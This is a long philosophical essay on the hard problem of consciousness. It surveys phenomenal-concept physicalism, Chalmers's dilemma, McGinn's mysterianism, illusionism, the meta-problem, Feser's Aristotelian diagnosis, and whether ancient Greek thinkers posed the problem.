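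A deduction would not explain why the identity holds either, because it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he used two names, but not why he was Samuel Clemens. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, makes the same point about the usual wording of the hard problem. Asking how the brain "gives rise to" experience assumes that they are two things. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is something else, but the books on Papineau's shelves do not give rise to his library because they are his library.

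Chalmers disputes the examples, and he and Jackson have argued that someone with enough information could deduce the truths about water. Papineau has a good reply. If specialists cannot agree whether only the facts about experience resist deduction, ordinary people's puzzlement about consciousness probably does not come from noticing that only these facts do. He adds that Levine, who originally blamed the puzzlement on the missing deduction, has since come to blame it on intuitive dualism.

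The diagnosis also changes how one should read Kripke, who said that "pain is C-fibre firing" seems as though it could have been false even if it is true. Papineau thinks that it simply seems false. Someone who does not know that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman will say that Cicero might not have been Tully, but only because he thinks they were two men. On Papineau's view, we likewise find zombies possible because we think pain and C-fibre firing are two things. A physicalist then only has to explain why a true identity seems false, not how it could seem accidental.

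Papineau originally attributed the gap to a mistake he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When you think about pain using a phenomenal concept, you feel some version of pain, if only a faint imagined one, but you feel nothing of the kind when you think about C-fibre firing. The scientific concept leaves the feeling out in this sense, and the fallacy is to conclude that the concept is not about the feeling. A concept can be about something without producing it, just as you can think about measles without getting a rash.

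This explanation is neat but seems to predict too much. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* presents the objection that it predicts an intuition of distinctness in cases where we have none. For example, thinking "the sensation that dentists try to prevent" causes no pain, yet nobody finds it hard to believe that this description refers to pain. In *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, Robinson offers another account of the intuition that involves no faulty reasoning and is compatible with dualism. Papineau has since become open to a range of other explanations.

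Papineau's claim that we feel a gap because we are intuitive dualists does not depend on any one explanation of why we are. But a dualist can accept the claim and say that the identity of conscious states with physical states seems false because it is false. Papineau replies that pains have physical effects, and that physical causes are already enough to produce those effects, so pains are very probably among those causes.

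### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers accepts that phenomenal concepts are special, but he doubts that any special feature of them could both explain the gap and have a physical explanation of its own, as the strategy requires. He asks whether a zombie's concepts would have the feature.

If a phenomenal concept is by definition a concept of an experience, then a zombie trivially has none, because it has no experiences. Chalmers thinks it would be unfair to win the argument by definition, so he lets his opponents describe phenomenal concepts without mentioning experience, for example as concepts that a thinker applies to inner states directly, without relying on any description.

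If we can conceive of zombies whose concepts lack the feature, then the physical facts do not explain why our concepts have it, for the same reason that they do not explain why we have experiences. There is then an explanatory gap about the concept of pain instead of about pain itself.

Suppose instead that zombies must have the feature. Chalmers argues that they would still not be in our epistemic situation, meaning that their beliefs would differ from ours in truth and justification. He imagines a zombie version of Mary leaving her black-and-white room. She gains some abilities, such as sorting red things together, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she does not learn what it is like to see red, because for her it is not like anything. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in some sense beyond the performance of functions. If two people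 had this argument in our world, he and the type-B physicalist would agree that the one who says yes is right. In the zombie world, the one who says no seems to be right. If zombies have the feature and we know something that they do not, the feature cannot explain that knowledge.

In summary:

1. We can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who do not share our epistemic situation.
2. Either we can conceive of such duplicates without the special feature, or we can conceive of them with it.
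3. If we can conceive of them without it, the physical facts do not explain the feature.
4. If we can conceive of them with it, the feature does not explain our epistemic situation.
5. So no feature both has a physical explanation and explains our epistemic situation.

"Explain" here means making it transparent why one thing holds given another, which is the kind of explanation that we lack for pain.

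The quotation model illustrates the dilemma. An engineer could build a machine that embeds one of its own states, N, in a representation that means "that state". The machine could then register that it is in *that state* now. If the engineer replaced N with a different state, M, that did the same job, the machine's knowledge would not change. But Mary's knowledge would be different if the rose had looked green to her. Stipulating that the embedded state is an experience might account for what Mary learns, but only by taking experience for granted.

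A physicalist might settle for explaining only why our beliefs about brains and our beliefs about feelings do not follow from each other. Hill's idea that we reason about the two separately could explain this. Chalmers grants that the same would be true of zombies and that physics could explain it. But he objects that Hill's idea explains only how Mary's beliefs are connected, while Jackson's argument begins from what she comes to know.

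Chalmers concludes only that the strategy does not support type-B physicalism, not that the dilemma refutes it. He recommends that type-B physicalists accept a gap between physics and phenomenal concepts and defend their view in another way.

### How type-B physicalists reply

Papineau accepts both halves of the dilemma and denies that either is a problem. Since the phenomenal concept of pain uses pain, we can think about the concept in two ways, physiologically or through the feeling it uses. When we think about it in the second way, there will be a gap between physiology and the concept, for the same reason as before. Chalmers says that this leads to a circle or an endless series of explanations. Papineau is willing to repeat the explanation at every level.

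Papineau thinks that everything he has said about us would also be true of zombies that have the feature. The zombie Mary would acquire a new concept when she left her room and learn that seeing red is *that* state. Zombie philosophers would have a stubborn intuition that their minds were distinct from their brains. We imagine that these zombies lack something we have, but if physicalism is true, this is impossible, so a theory does not have to account for the difference.

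Silicon duplicates are more awkward for type-B physicalists, because many of them allow that such duplicates might really exist and might not be conscious. Papineau answers that the duplicates would have their own property, "schmonsciousness", and would know about it just as we know about consciousness. Chalmers rejects this kind of proposal because people who conceive of a zombie conceive of a being with no inner life to know about, not one with a different but equally rich inner life.

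Balog concedes more, agreeing that no purely physical description of our concepts explains what Mary learns. Only a description that mentions experience explains it, and the physical facts do not make clear why that description is true. But if physicalism is right, the two descriptions pick out the same fact, and whether one fact makes another intelligible may depend on how we describe them. So Chalmers has found only another gap in explanation. To conclude anything about what exists, he needs the principle that such gaps reveal a difference in the world, the principle that the strategy calls into question.

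Another objection, from *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, is that the strategy's supporters have to say phenomenal concepts merely refer to experiences without telling us anything about them, whereas in fact these concepts are "rich and theoretically committal". This counts against some versions more than others. Balog accepts that someone who attends to a pain grasps something essential about it, namely what it is like. She therefore has to say that a person can grasp what a pain is like without learning that it is physical. She accepts this because she thinks the feeling and the physiology are the same property presented in two ways.

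Balog calls the result a stalemate. Each side can defend its position by assuming its own starting point, and neither can refute the other without doing so. She thinks philosophers can decide between the two views only by comparing them as wholes, looking at how simple they are and how much they explain about causation, necessity and the laws of nature.

That seems right about the dilemma, but the strategy's supporters hoped for more than a stalemate. They wanted a physical explanation of the gap, as the next best thing to a physical explanation of pain. On Balog's account the explanation has to mention experience, so it will satisfy only people who already think that experience is physical. It gives them a plausible account of why the identity looks wrong, but it gives no one else a reason to accept the identity.

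### McGinn's argument for cognitive closure

Balog opens her paper by raising the possibility that consciousness is beyond our understanding. McGinn argued in 1989 that it is. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a concept of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are real anyway, and there is no reason to expect human minds to be able to grasp every property.

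McGinn first argues that an explanation of consciousness exists, even if we are closed to it. Brain states cause experiences, and he thinks they must do so because of some natural property of the brain, which he calls P. (Chalmers uses P for the complete microphysical truth.) Similarly, McGinn says, even if we could never find out how living things came from inorganic matter, we would rightly insist that this had a natural explanation and was neither a miracle nor a brute fact. Chalmers would reject the claim that there must be such a property, since he thinks the link between brain and experience may be a basic law with nothing further to explain it.

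People might hope to discover P, the property that links the brain to experience, by examining their own experiences or by examining the brain. Through introspection we learn only about the experience. However carefully a man attends to the pain in his toe, he will not find out how it depends on his nerves, and analysing the concept of pain will not tell him either. McGinn adds an argument about bats, whose experience of finding their way by echoes we cannot imagine. If we understood how a bat's brain produces that experience, we would surely have to understand what the experience is. We cannot understand that, so a general theory of how brains produce experiences is out of our reach, even if we could explain how our own brains do it.

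McGinn argues that examining the brain does not explain consciousness either, because the senses present things as having places, shapes and sizes. He asks readers to think of a property they might see in a brain that would make it obvious why the brain was conscious, and he expects them to fail, as they would with a rock. Experience does not seem to consist of smaller processes arranged in space, so discovering more such processes will not help explain it.

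Scientists often infer the existence of things they cannot perceive, so they might be able to infer P, the property that would explain consciousness. McGinn replies that they usually form the new concept by extending an old one, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. If nothing we can perceive in the brain helps explain consciousness, extensions of it won't either. Inference that doesn't rely on such extensions would not help either, because scientists introduce a new property only when they need it to explain their observations. What they observe in the brain has a physical explanation, so they never need to introduce consciousness to explain it, and therefore never need P.

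McGinn does not think greater intelligence would solve the problem. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail, so long as they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers might succeed, but he leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

McGinn regards the conclusion as partly good news. If P exists, the brain produces experience in as ordinary a way as the liver produces bile, and this seems magical only because our understanding is limited. The explanation might even be simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution and is widespread among animals, while language, which we understand better, came late. He also thinks we should stop relying on our intuitions about whether mind and brain could exist without each other, because we do not know what connects them.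 This would count against the zombie argument for dualism, but also against physicalists who are sure that zombies are impossible.

McGinn considers a diagnosis close to type-B physicalism. Perhaps the link between brains and feelings seems mysterious only because we know brains by perception and feelings by introspection, and it would still seem mysterious if we had the explanation. He doubts this because we easily understand connections between something we see and something we touch. He thinks that if we knew P, the property that explains the link, we would no longer be puzzled. Papineau's account suggests that we would still be puzzled, since our intuitive dualism seems to survive any amount of evidence.

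### Objections to McGinn

McGinn argues that we could state a problem clearly even if its answer were beyond us. He imagines a mind that can form concepts only of what it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container has a higher pressure when it is hotter, and could wonder why, but it could never find out because it could not form the concept of a molecule. The argument is convincing because asking how two things are connected requires concepts of the two things but not of the connection.

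McGinn has a harder time showing that we could not extend our concepts far enough. He allows that our mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and physicists use mathematics to describe things that are nothing like small versions of ordinary objects. He also considers the two sources of evidence separately. Observations of the brain alone may never require us to mention experience, but scientists can also ask people what they are feeling and compare the answers with their brain activity. His warning against applying concepts from one side to the other does not rule out a new concept devised to explain the combined evidence.

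Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, agrees that human minds may well be closed to some properties, but he objects to McGinn's reason for thinking that P is one of them, which is that no spatial property could explain consciousness. If that is true, P is not spatial. But Descartes's dualism counts as non-naturalistic because it holds that nothing spatial could explain consciousness, and McGinn himself classes that theory as supernatural. McGinn also wants P to be common ground between brain and mind, and it is unclear what a non-spatial property could have in common with the rest of the brain. To avoid this serious difficulty, McGinn could say that P is spatial in some way that we cannot conceive, but then he would need another reason for thinking that perception and inference could never lead us to it.

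Jerry Fodor, reviewing a collection of McGinn's papers in the London Review of Books, agreed that the problem was real but was not satisfied by McGinn's solution. He argued that an explanation is always an explanation for us, and asked how one that only God could follow would differ from having none at all. He thought people mostly judge something compatible with materialism if they can imagine being able to explain it, so a materialism that could never explain consciousness would hardly be worth defending. McGinn would reply that reality does not depend on what humans can conceive. That is a fair answer to the claim that P could not exist, but it gives no reason to believe that P does exist.

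### McGinn's later restatements

In his essay on the epistemology of the mind–body problem, McGinn puts the point in terms of methods instead of concepts. He argues that finding out which brain states go with which experiences will not settle which theory of mind and body is true, because every theory is consistent with the same correlations. He compares our position to trying to measure a mountain with a floppy ruler. This claim is more modest than his 1989 one, because he allows that someone may one day find a better method, although he cannot see what it would be.

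In *Mysterian News*, McGinn (2026) predicts that this view, which the philosopher Owen Flanagan named "mysterianism", will become the orthodox position within twenty to fifty years. The blog post responds to a New York Times column that had expressed sympathy with the view. McGinn offers no new argument for the view there, and growing popularity would not be an argument for it.

In a reply to a reader of the post, McGinn repeats that the problem is not intrinsically very difficult, only difficult for us. He would not rule out that AI could solve it, because an AI would not have the biases of creatures that depend on their senses, but he adds that we might not understand the solution. This is the possibility he left open in 1989, of a mind that forms its concepts in some other way. People would then face Fodor's question in practice, because they would have to decide whether to believe an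 explanation that none of them could follow. McGinn does not say how they could check it.

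## The view that philosophers created the problem

McGinn believes that the hard problem has an answer, even if no human will ever understand it. Patricia Churchland, Daniel Dennett, Keith Frankish and Edward Feser think the problem comes from a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is. Churchland thinks philosophers have treated ignorance as if it were a discovery. Dennett thinks they have added an extra item to the list of things to explain. Frankish blames introspection, and Feser blames a theory of matter that philosophers adopted in the seventeenth century. One can accept any of these diagnoses without the others. Feser, for example, is not a physicalist.

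### Churchland's charge of arguing from ignorance

To hornswoggle someone is to trick them, and Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, accuses philosophers of tricking themselves with a bad argument:

1. Science understands very little about some phenomenon.
2. So we know that science can never explain it.

If we do not understand a phenomenon, all that follows is that we do not understand it. Churchland once heard an odd rapping in the woods at night and did not know what caused it. She could not conclude that the cause was unearthly, since it might have been a raccoon gnawing on the compost bin.

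Philosophers often say they cannot imagine how the brain could produce experience. Churchland thinks this inability is only a fact about the philosophers. Suppose a woman says she can imagine how the brain coordinates the senses with movement but not how it produces experience. Nobody knows the details of either, so what she imagines must be vague, perhaps sensory neurons passing signals to other neurons that drive the muscles. If that counts as imagining an explanation, she can imagine one for experience just as easily, by supposing the neurons in between produce it.

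People are also bad at judging in advance which problems are hard. Before the twentieth century, people thought more data would resolve a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took Einstein's revolution in physics. Finding out what stars are made of looked very hard because nobody could fetch a sample, until scientists learned to identify chemical elements from starlight.

Churchland therefore distrusts the division into easy and hard problems. Nobody understands how the brain stores a signature so that a person can write it recognisably with either hand, a foot or the mouth, yet this counts as an easy problem. It is also unclear which states pose the hard problem. Dropping a brick on a bare foot certainly hurts, but philosophers disagree about whether knowing where one's limbs are involves any feeling, and it is hard to say whether eye movements or thoughts feel like anything.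 She also objects that the division rules out by definition any theory on which attention and short-term memory are part of what makes a state conscious. People often become aware of something only when they turn their attention to it, so she thinks such theories should be judged on the evidence.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replied that his argument has no premise about what we do not know or cannot imagine. Nobody yet knows how the brain coordinates the senses with movement, but finding the mechanism would be enough to explain it. He thinks that finding a mechanism might not be enough to explain experience. He accepts that attention and experience may be closely linked, and says that borderline cases should not make us doubt the clear ones.

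The charge of arguing from ignorance does not apply to Chalmers, though it does apply to anyone who concludes that an explanation is impossible because we have none today. Churchland has a better objection. She asks what evidence there is that scientists could explain all the functions and still leave experience unexplained, and points out that being able to imagine this is not evidence for it. Chalmers calls the claim a conceptual point. But if the main support for it is that people can imagine the functions without the experience, someone who distrusts imagination has little reason to accept it. According to *Why are we still being hornswoggled?* (2017), nobody has given an argument that there is a "Hard Phenomenon" to explain, and some ways of responding to the intuitions about Mary, bats and zombies hide the lack of one.

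Churchland advises studying the brain to see how far that gets us, and people can follow this advice without sharing her diagnosis. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) set the hard problem aside in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to judge whether AI systems are conscious. They ask instead which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They think people with very different views of what consciousness is can work on that question together, so long as they accept that such connections exist.

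### Dennett's list of functions

Chalmers complained that Churchland never says outright whether functions are all that need explaining. Dennett says that they are, and argues for it by listing what impresses him about his own consciousness. His list includes delight in some things and dismay at others, sinking feelings of foreboding, an inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and the tears that come when he remembers the death of someone he loved. Each of these, he argues, is the performance of a function or a tendency to perform one, and without these functional differences he could not tell what he was thinking about. If he subtracts them all, "nothing is left beyond a weird conviction", which some people have, that there remains a quality with no power to move or annoy anyone or remind them of anything.

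The view that pain is nothing beyond its effects is more persuasive than it first sounds. Suppose a man stubs his toe on a bed, and the effects of the pain are removed one at a time. He no longer limps or swears. The pain does not draw his attention or bother him, and he does not want it to stop. He will not remember it or avoid the bed because of it. Someone who insists that he is still in as much pain as before has to say what makes this state a pain, and has few features left to cite.

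Dennett thinks brain scientists once made a similar mistake about perception. He imagines a neuroscientist called Crock, who admits that he has said almost nothing about perception itself, meaning the analysis and understanding of what the eyes take in. This analysis begins in the retina, but scientists, like Crock, used to think that the eyes sent a picture to a screen somewhere in the brain, where the work of understanding it began. Once someone has explained each stage of the analysis, there is no separate job of perceiving left to explain. Dennett expects the same of the felt qualities of experience, provided that theorists break them down into functions from the start, and he draws a similar comparison with life. In a later paper, he describes the hard problem as a "theorist's illusion" that calls for therapy.

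Dennett also attacks Chalmers's proposal to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge. He says that physicists had independent evidence for mass and charge, whereas the only evidence for a basic property of experience is that people believe in it. He argues that the same reasoning would justify adding cuteness to physics, because some things are simply cute and it is hard to say why.

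Chalmers's main reply is that Dennett assumes what he needs to prove. The two disagree about whether a feeling of foreboding consists entirely in what it makes a person do, so including it in a list of functions doesn't settle the question. The list also omits how emotions feel and how the visual field looks, which Chalmers finds most obvious when he attends to his own mind. He suspects that Dennett is describing himself from the outside, where mostly reactions and abilities are visible.

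The subtraction would not prove Dennett's point even if it worked. Chalmers borrows a comparison from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. Without hue, there may be nothing worth mentioning left of how a colour looks, but it does not follow that colour is only hue. Similarly, pain could be more than what it does, even if there is no such thing as a pain that does nothing.

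Chalmers replies to Dennett's demand for independent evidence that experience is "a phenomenon to be explained in its own right", not something postulated to explain something else. A physicist who introduces a new particle should say what it explains, but a person with a sore toe feels the pain and does not postulate it. Dennett's demand makes sense only if functions are the only data, which is again the point in dispute.

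Chalmers admits that Dennett could accuse him of the same fault, since his own arguments start from a concept of consciousness that Dennett rejects. He answers that the burden of proof is on Dennett, because most people think something beyond the functions needs explaining and Dennett himself calls his position counterintuitive. Dennett could still be right even if he has to argue first, but he would then need to explain why so many people mistakenly think something is left over.

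### Frankish's illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares explaining experience to explaining someone's apparent ability to move objects by thought. A scientist could revise physics to allow for the ability, which is how dualists treat experience, or look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, as most physicalists do. She could also suspect a trick and try to find out how it works, which is the approach Frankish recommends.

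On his view, experiences do not have phenomenal properties. They have physical properties, which he calls quasi-phenomenal, that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal. When the man stubs his toe, his brain registers where the damage is and how bad it is, and this sets off many reactions, memories and urges. The man cannot introspect most of these details. Instead, he finds one simple feel, the throb.

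The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares consciousness to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three-dimensional space. Richard Gregory built a real object that looks ungainly from most angles but looks just like the impossible triangle from one. Humphrey suggests that a brain state can likewise seem unremarkable to a scientist and magical to the person who has it. People who learn how the illusion works will still have it, just as people who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion still see unequal lines.

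According to Frankish, philosophers made the mistake of trusting the appearance of phenomenal properties and then asking how a brain could produce such properties, but they did not create the appearance. Humphrey thinks evolution did, because creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in staying alive.

Many physicalists partly agree with Frankish. They say that feelings are real, but that we are wrong to think of them as private or impossible to describe. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and doubts that it is a stable position. He asks what a feeling without those features could be, other than the brain's tendency to represent itself as having one. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers agrees that only strong illusionism, which denies that phenomenal properties exist, could dissolve the hard problem. He argues that even if pain turned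 out to be physical and easy to describe, we still would not know why it feels like anything.

Frankish argues mainly that illusion is the simplest explanation. If a supposed property resists physical explanation and shows up only from one point of view, it probably does not exist. Mary's discovery and the conceivability of zombies are then at least as good evidence that phenomenal properties do not exist as that they are non-physical. This argument requires that we can be wrong about our own experiences, and Frankish thinks we can. To remember a pain or complain about it, a person has to represent it in some way, and representations can be inaccurate. We cannot check a pain without relying on introspection, the way we can check whether a stick in water is really bent by taking it out.

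The usual objection to illusionism is Kripke's point that if I seem to feel pain, I do. Frankish replies that "seem" can mean two things. If it means that I have an experience with a certain feel, then I obviously have one. But illusionists mean that I represent myself as having one, which I could do without having it. Chalmers accepts that this is coherent. For example, he thinks visual experience seems detailed across the whole visual field but isn't. This mistake is a false judgement, which need not be a further experience.

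Chalmers prefers a simpler objection, which is that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if it were true, nobody would. He models this on G. E. Moore, who pointed to his own hands to prove that there is an external world. An illusionist can say that people do feel pain, in the sense that their brains register damage and act to limit it. Chalmers answers that this is not the sense in which it is obvious that people feel pain. An illusionist can also say that the theory predicts Chalmers will find it obviously false. He agrees, but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not his finding it obvious that there is pain.

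This repeats the 1997 claim that experience is a datum. Frankish accepts reports of experience as data, but he thinks science may overturn what people report, as it may with any observation. To rule this out, realists have to say, as Chalmers does, that we are acquainted with our experiences directly and not through any causal process. Frankish objects that such acquaintance would be no use to us, because thinking or saying that one is in pain requires a representation, which could still be wrong. His reply to critics, *Not Disillusioned* (2016), adds that it is an open question whether what we call conscious experience involves phenomenal properties or only the illusion of them. Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* reports a similar worry from Levine, who finds it unclear how acquaintance with experience can provide data for a theory.

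Frankish is right that realists cannot present the existence of phenomenal properties as a fact that a neutral party must accept. But this gives someone with a sore toe little reason to doubt that it hurts. To have good reason to doubt it, they would need to see how the toe could seem to hurt exactly as it does if no phenomenal property were involved. Frankish offers no detailed theory of this, and argues only that illusionists should try to construct one.

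Some philosophers who share part of Frankish's view still object to it. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia agrees that phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but he rejects physicalism. He thinks that physicalist illusionism undermines the evidence on which our physical picture of the world is based. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, is sceptical that people in general are under any such illusion. He traces many problems in the philosophy of mind to technical terms, such as "qualia" and "phenomenal property", that philosophers define in terms of one another. If he is right, philosophers created the problem in a more literal sense than Frankish suggests. There is also an ethical worry that illusionists deny what makes suffering matter. Frankish (2024) says this worry should make illusionists cautious about promoting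 their view, even if it might be true.

### The meta-problem and the debunking argument

What Chalmers calls the meta-problem is the problem of explaining why people think and say that there is a hard problem. Strictly speaking it is an easy problem, because saying things is behaviour. Everyone faces it, whether or not phenomenal properties exist.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers sketches an explanation of why people think there is a hard problem. A well-designed brain would keep track of its own states without keeping track of the machinery behind them, for the same reason that a driver needs a fuel gauge but not a diagram of the engine. Such a brain would represent its states as simple and directly known. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program roughly along these lines. Its reports resemble human reports about experience in some respects, although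 few people would think the program conscious. Chalmers regards his sketch as a start and says that both realists and illusionists could accept it.

Suppose that scientists complete the explanation. Illusionists can then argue as follows:

1. People are convinced that they have experiences that pose a hard problem.
2. A complete explanation of this conviction mentions mechanisms in the brain and no phenomenal properties.
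3. So people would have the conviction whether or not there were phenomenal properties.
4. If people would be convinced of something whether or not it was true, their conviction is no evidence for it.
5. So the conviction is no evidence for phenomenal properties.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. People have made the same kind of argument about God, that if we can explain why people believe in gods without mentioning any gods, the belief is no evidence that gods exist. The argument about consciousness leaves open whether phenomenal properties exist, so illusionists have to add that we have no other good evidence for them.

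Chalmers has replied that an experience is part of the belief we form about it, in which case nobody could explain the belief without explaining the experience. He also appeals to acquaintance again, and Frankish's objection applies to that reply too.

His best reply is that line 3 does not follow from line 2. A physicist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you entirely in terms of particles, without using the word "table". This would not show that you would have held the belief without the table, because the particles in the explanation include those that make up the table. Similarly, if pain is C-fibre firing, an explanation that mentions C-fibres already includes pain, whatever words it uses. Type-B physicalists can therefore reject line 3. So can Russellian monists, who also count experience among the causes of what we think and say. Epiphenomenalists have to accept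 line 3 because they deny that experience has this causal role.

Chalmers admits that if the structure of the brain's processes is enough to explain why we believe in experience, it looks like a coincidence that the belief is true, which remains uncomfortable for realists. He thinks their most promising response is to show that experience itself plays the causal role in those processes. He does not claim to have shown this, and he thinks neither realists nor illusionists have a satisfactory answer to the charge that their view is absurd.

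In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) holds that solving the meta-problem would leave nothing to explain. Anyone who disagrees has to say what could justify continued confidence in phenomenal properties after science has explained away every intuition in their favour. But White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions can explain in its own way why people report a hard problem, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct without first assuming one of the positions. Papineau's intuitive dualism, for example, explains why we are puzzled without denying that pain is real. White's argument does not show that all the explanations are equally good, but it suggests that solving the meta-problem would not change many people's minds.

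### Feser's diagnosis

Feser, a Catholic philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, accepts that phenomenal qualities exist. In a 2021 blog post, he argues that the hard problem comes from the modern idea of matter. When materialists say that everything is matter, they mean an abstract construct that nobody can perceive, not the hard earth of everyday life. They inherited this construct from Descartes, whose dualism they reject. It leaves out colours and felt warmth, which Galileo and others had excluded from physics, so materialists and Cartesian dualists both struggle to explain how such matter is related to awareness. Feser (2020) traces this mystery, along with those at the frontiers of cosmology and particle physics, to when philosophers replaced the medieval Aristotelian view of nature with a mechanical one.

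Feser (2024) returned to the subject in a post, "The problem with the 'hard problem'", prompted by Robert Lawrence Kuhn's survey of theories of consciousness, which includes a section on Feser's work. *Feser's Neo-Thomistic, Neo-Aristotelian, Common-Sense Dualism*, published by Closer to Truth, describes his remedy as accepting colours, sounds and meanings again as objective features of the world, which would dissolve the hard problem as a conceptual mistake. Feser could agree with Chalmers that descriptions of structure and function will never explain the feeling of pain, but he would deny that these descriptions tell us everything about matter.

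Chalmers considers two suggestions of this kind, that we underestimate the physical and that Descartes has influenced us too much. He grants that a thin conception of matter accounts for some of our puzzlement. But he points out that the central intuition, that explaining functions does not explain experience, is about experience, and a richer conception of matter does not change it. He also says that the core of the hard problem is our experience of qualities, not the qualities themselves. Even if redness is on the surface of the tomato, as common sense has it, we can still ask why anything happens in Mary's mind when light from the tomato reaches her eyes. An Aristotelian can answer that sensing is just one of the things living animals do, but a type-A physicalist says much the same, and Chalmers would put the same question to both.

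A reviewer of one of Feser's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Feser defines the mechanical picture only negatively, as the opposite of Aristotle's, and attributes it to no one in particular. This makes it hard to tell what we would have to give up. Feser also holds that the human intellect is immaterial, so he has to explain how it relates to the body. Followers of Aquinas usually say that this causes no trouble because soul and body form a single substance. Otte (2025), in *Thomist Anthropology and the Problem of Causal Interface*, replies that they understate how dualistic Aquinas was, since Aquinas thought that the soul moves the body and acts on it through a "corporeal spirit". If Otte is right, returning to Aquinas would bring back a version of the dualist's problem of how the mind can move the body.

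Historians can check one consequence of Feser's diagnosis. If a particular conception of matter created the hard problem, people who did not hold that conception should not have been troubled by the problem.

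## Whether the problem is 2,500 years old

Feser's diagnosis implies that the hard problem troubled nobody before the mechanical conception of matter. Many philosophers would date the trouble much earlier. Ludwig writes in *The Mind–Body Problem* that scientists and philosophers have been asking since the ancient world how mental and physical phenomena are related. People who complain that philosophy makes no progress often start from the same period, and so treat the hard problem as the latest stage in 2,500 years of failure. That complaint is fair only if the Greeks were asking the same question as Levine and Chalmers.

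### What the Greeks asked

In *Why Isn't the Mind-Body Problem Ancient?* (1966), the American philosopher Wallace Matson argued that among the Greeks "mind-body identity was taken for granted", and that no classical text denies that sensing is a bodily process from start to finish (quoted in Sorabji 1974, *Body and Soul in Aristotle*). Matson knew that many Greeks believed in a soul that could outlive the body, but he argued that they counted sense perception as bodily and that the part that might survive was the intellect. A Greek could therefore believe in an immortal soul and still regard pain as bodily. Descartes drew the line between soul and body differently, grouping pain with doubt and arithmetic.

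Aristotle's account of the soul is especially hard to fit to the modern question. He often thought of the soul as a set of capacities, including the capacity to take in food and grow, so on his view plants have souls. Sorabji points out that Aristotle has no word for what Descartes called *cogitatio*, or consciousness. Aristotle held that anger is a boiling of the blood around the heart in the way that a house is bricks, and a desire to retaliate in the way that a house is a shelter. A builder who has put the bricks together properly does not have to add a shelter to them, and Aristotle likewise did not have to explain how the boiling produces a separate desire.

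Although this sounds like materialism, Sorabji thinks Aristotle was neither a materialist nor a forerunner of Descartes. Aristotle also wrote that smelling is something besides being affected by an odour, and Sorabji takes this to mean awareness of the odour. So Aristotle distinguished an odour's physical effect from awareness of the odour, but he did not go on to suggest that physiology might be unable to explain that awareness.

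*Why isn't the mind-body problem medieval?* (King, 2005) extends Matson's claim to the Middle Ages, on the ground that medieval philosophy continued ancient philosophy in Latin and within the Church. The claim also fits the Persian philosopher Avicenna, although he argued in the eleventh century that the soul is not the body. He imagined a man created floating in the air, with no sensations, who would still be aware that he existed. But this argument concerns the self and the intellect, and Avicenna thought that seeing and feeling pain need bodily organs. He therefore separated the intellect from the body but not sensation, as Matson says the Greeks did.

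The missing word does not prove that the Greeks lacked the idea. According to *Mind and Body in Aristotle* (1978), W. F. R. Hardie argued in 1976 that the Greeks in general, including Aristotle when he was not writing technically, had expressions with the same range of meaning as our "conscious". Tuominen's *Problems with 'consciousness'* shows how easily a translator can mislead us. The Greek commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias wrote that someone who sees "perceives" that he is seeing, but a modern translator has him say that we are "conscious" of it. The Stoic Hierocles used the word *sunaisthêsis*, which translators have also rendered as "consciousness", for the awareness that makes a bull fight with its horns rather than another part of its body. Chalmers would class explaining this kind of awareness among the easy problems.

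Tuominen proposes a better test than vocabulary for whether an ancient author recognised the hard problem. We would need a passage in which the author discusses the inner quality of experience and explains why it is problematic. She finds such passages hard to find and concludes that the ancients did not explicitly formulate the problem. She also warns against inferring that they denied inner feelings or had no interest in anything similar.

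Matson's critics look to thinkers earlier than Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, consciousness already troubled philosophers 2,500 years ago, in ways that resemble contemporary worries. Its evidence comes from three philosophers of the fifth century BCE. Anaxagoras denied that anything new could emerge from more basic ingredients, so he held that everything contains a portion of everything else. Empedocles explained all qualities as ratios of earth, air, fire and water. Democritus explained the world by atoms whose shapes interlock, and said that sweetness, heat and colour exist only by convention, while in reality there are "atoms and void".

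Anaxagoras is weak evidence that the problem is 2,500 years old. He also asked how hair could come from what is not hair, so his puzzle was about how anything new arises, and feeling was not a special case. Karl Popper, in a text also called *Panpsychism*, adds that down to Democritus the Greeks regarded the mind as a very special kind of matter. People who believed that would have asked what kind of matter the mind was, and would not have been surprised that matter can feel.

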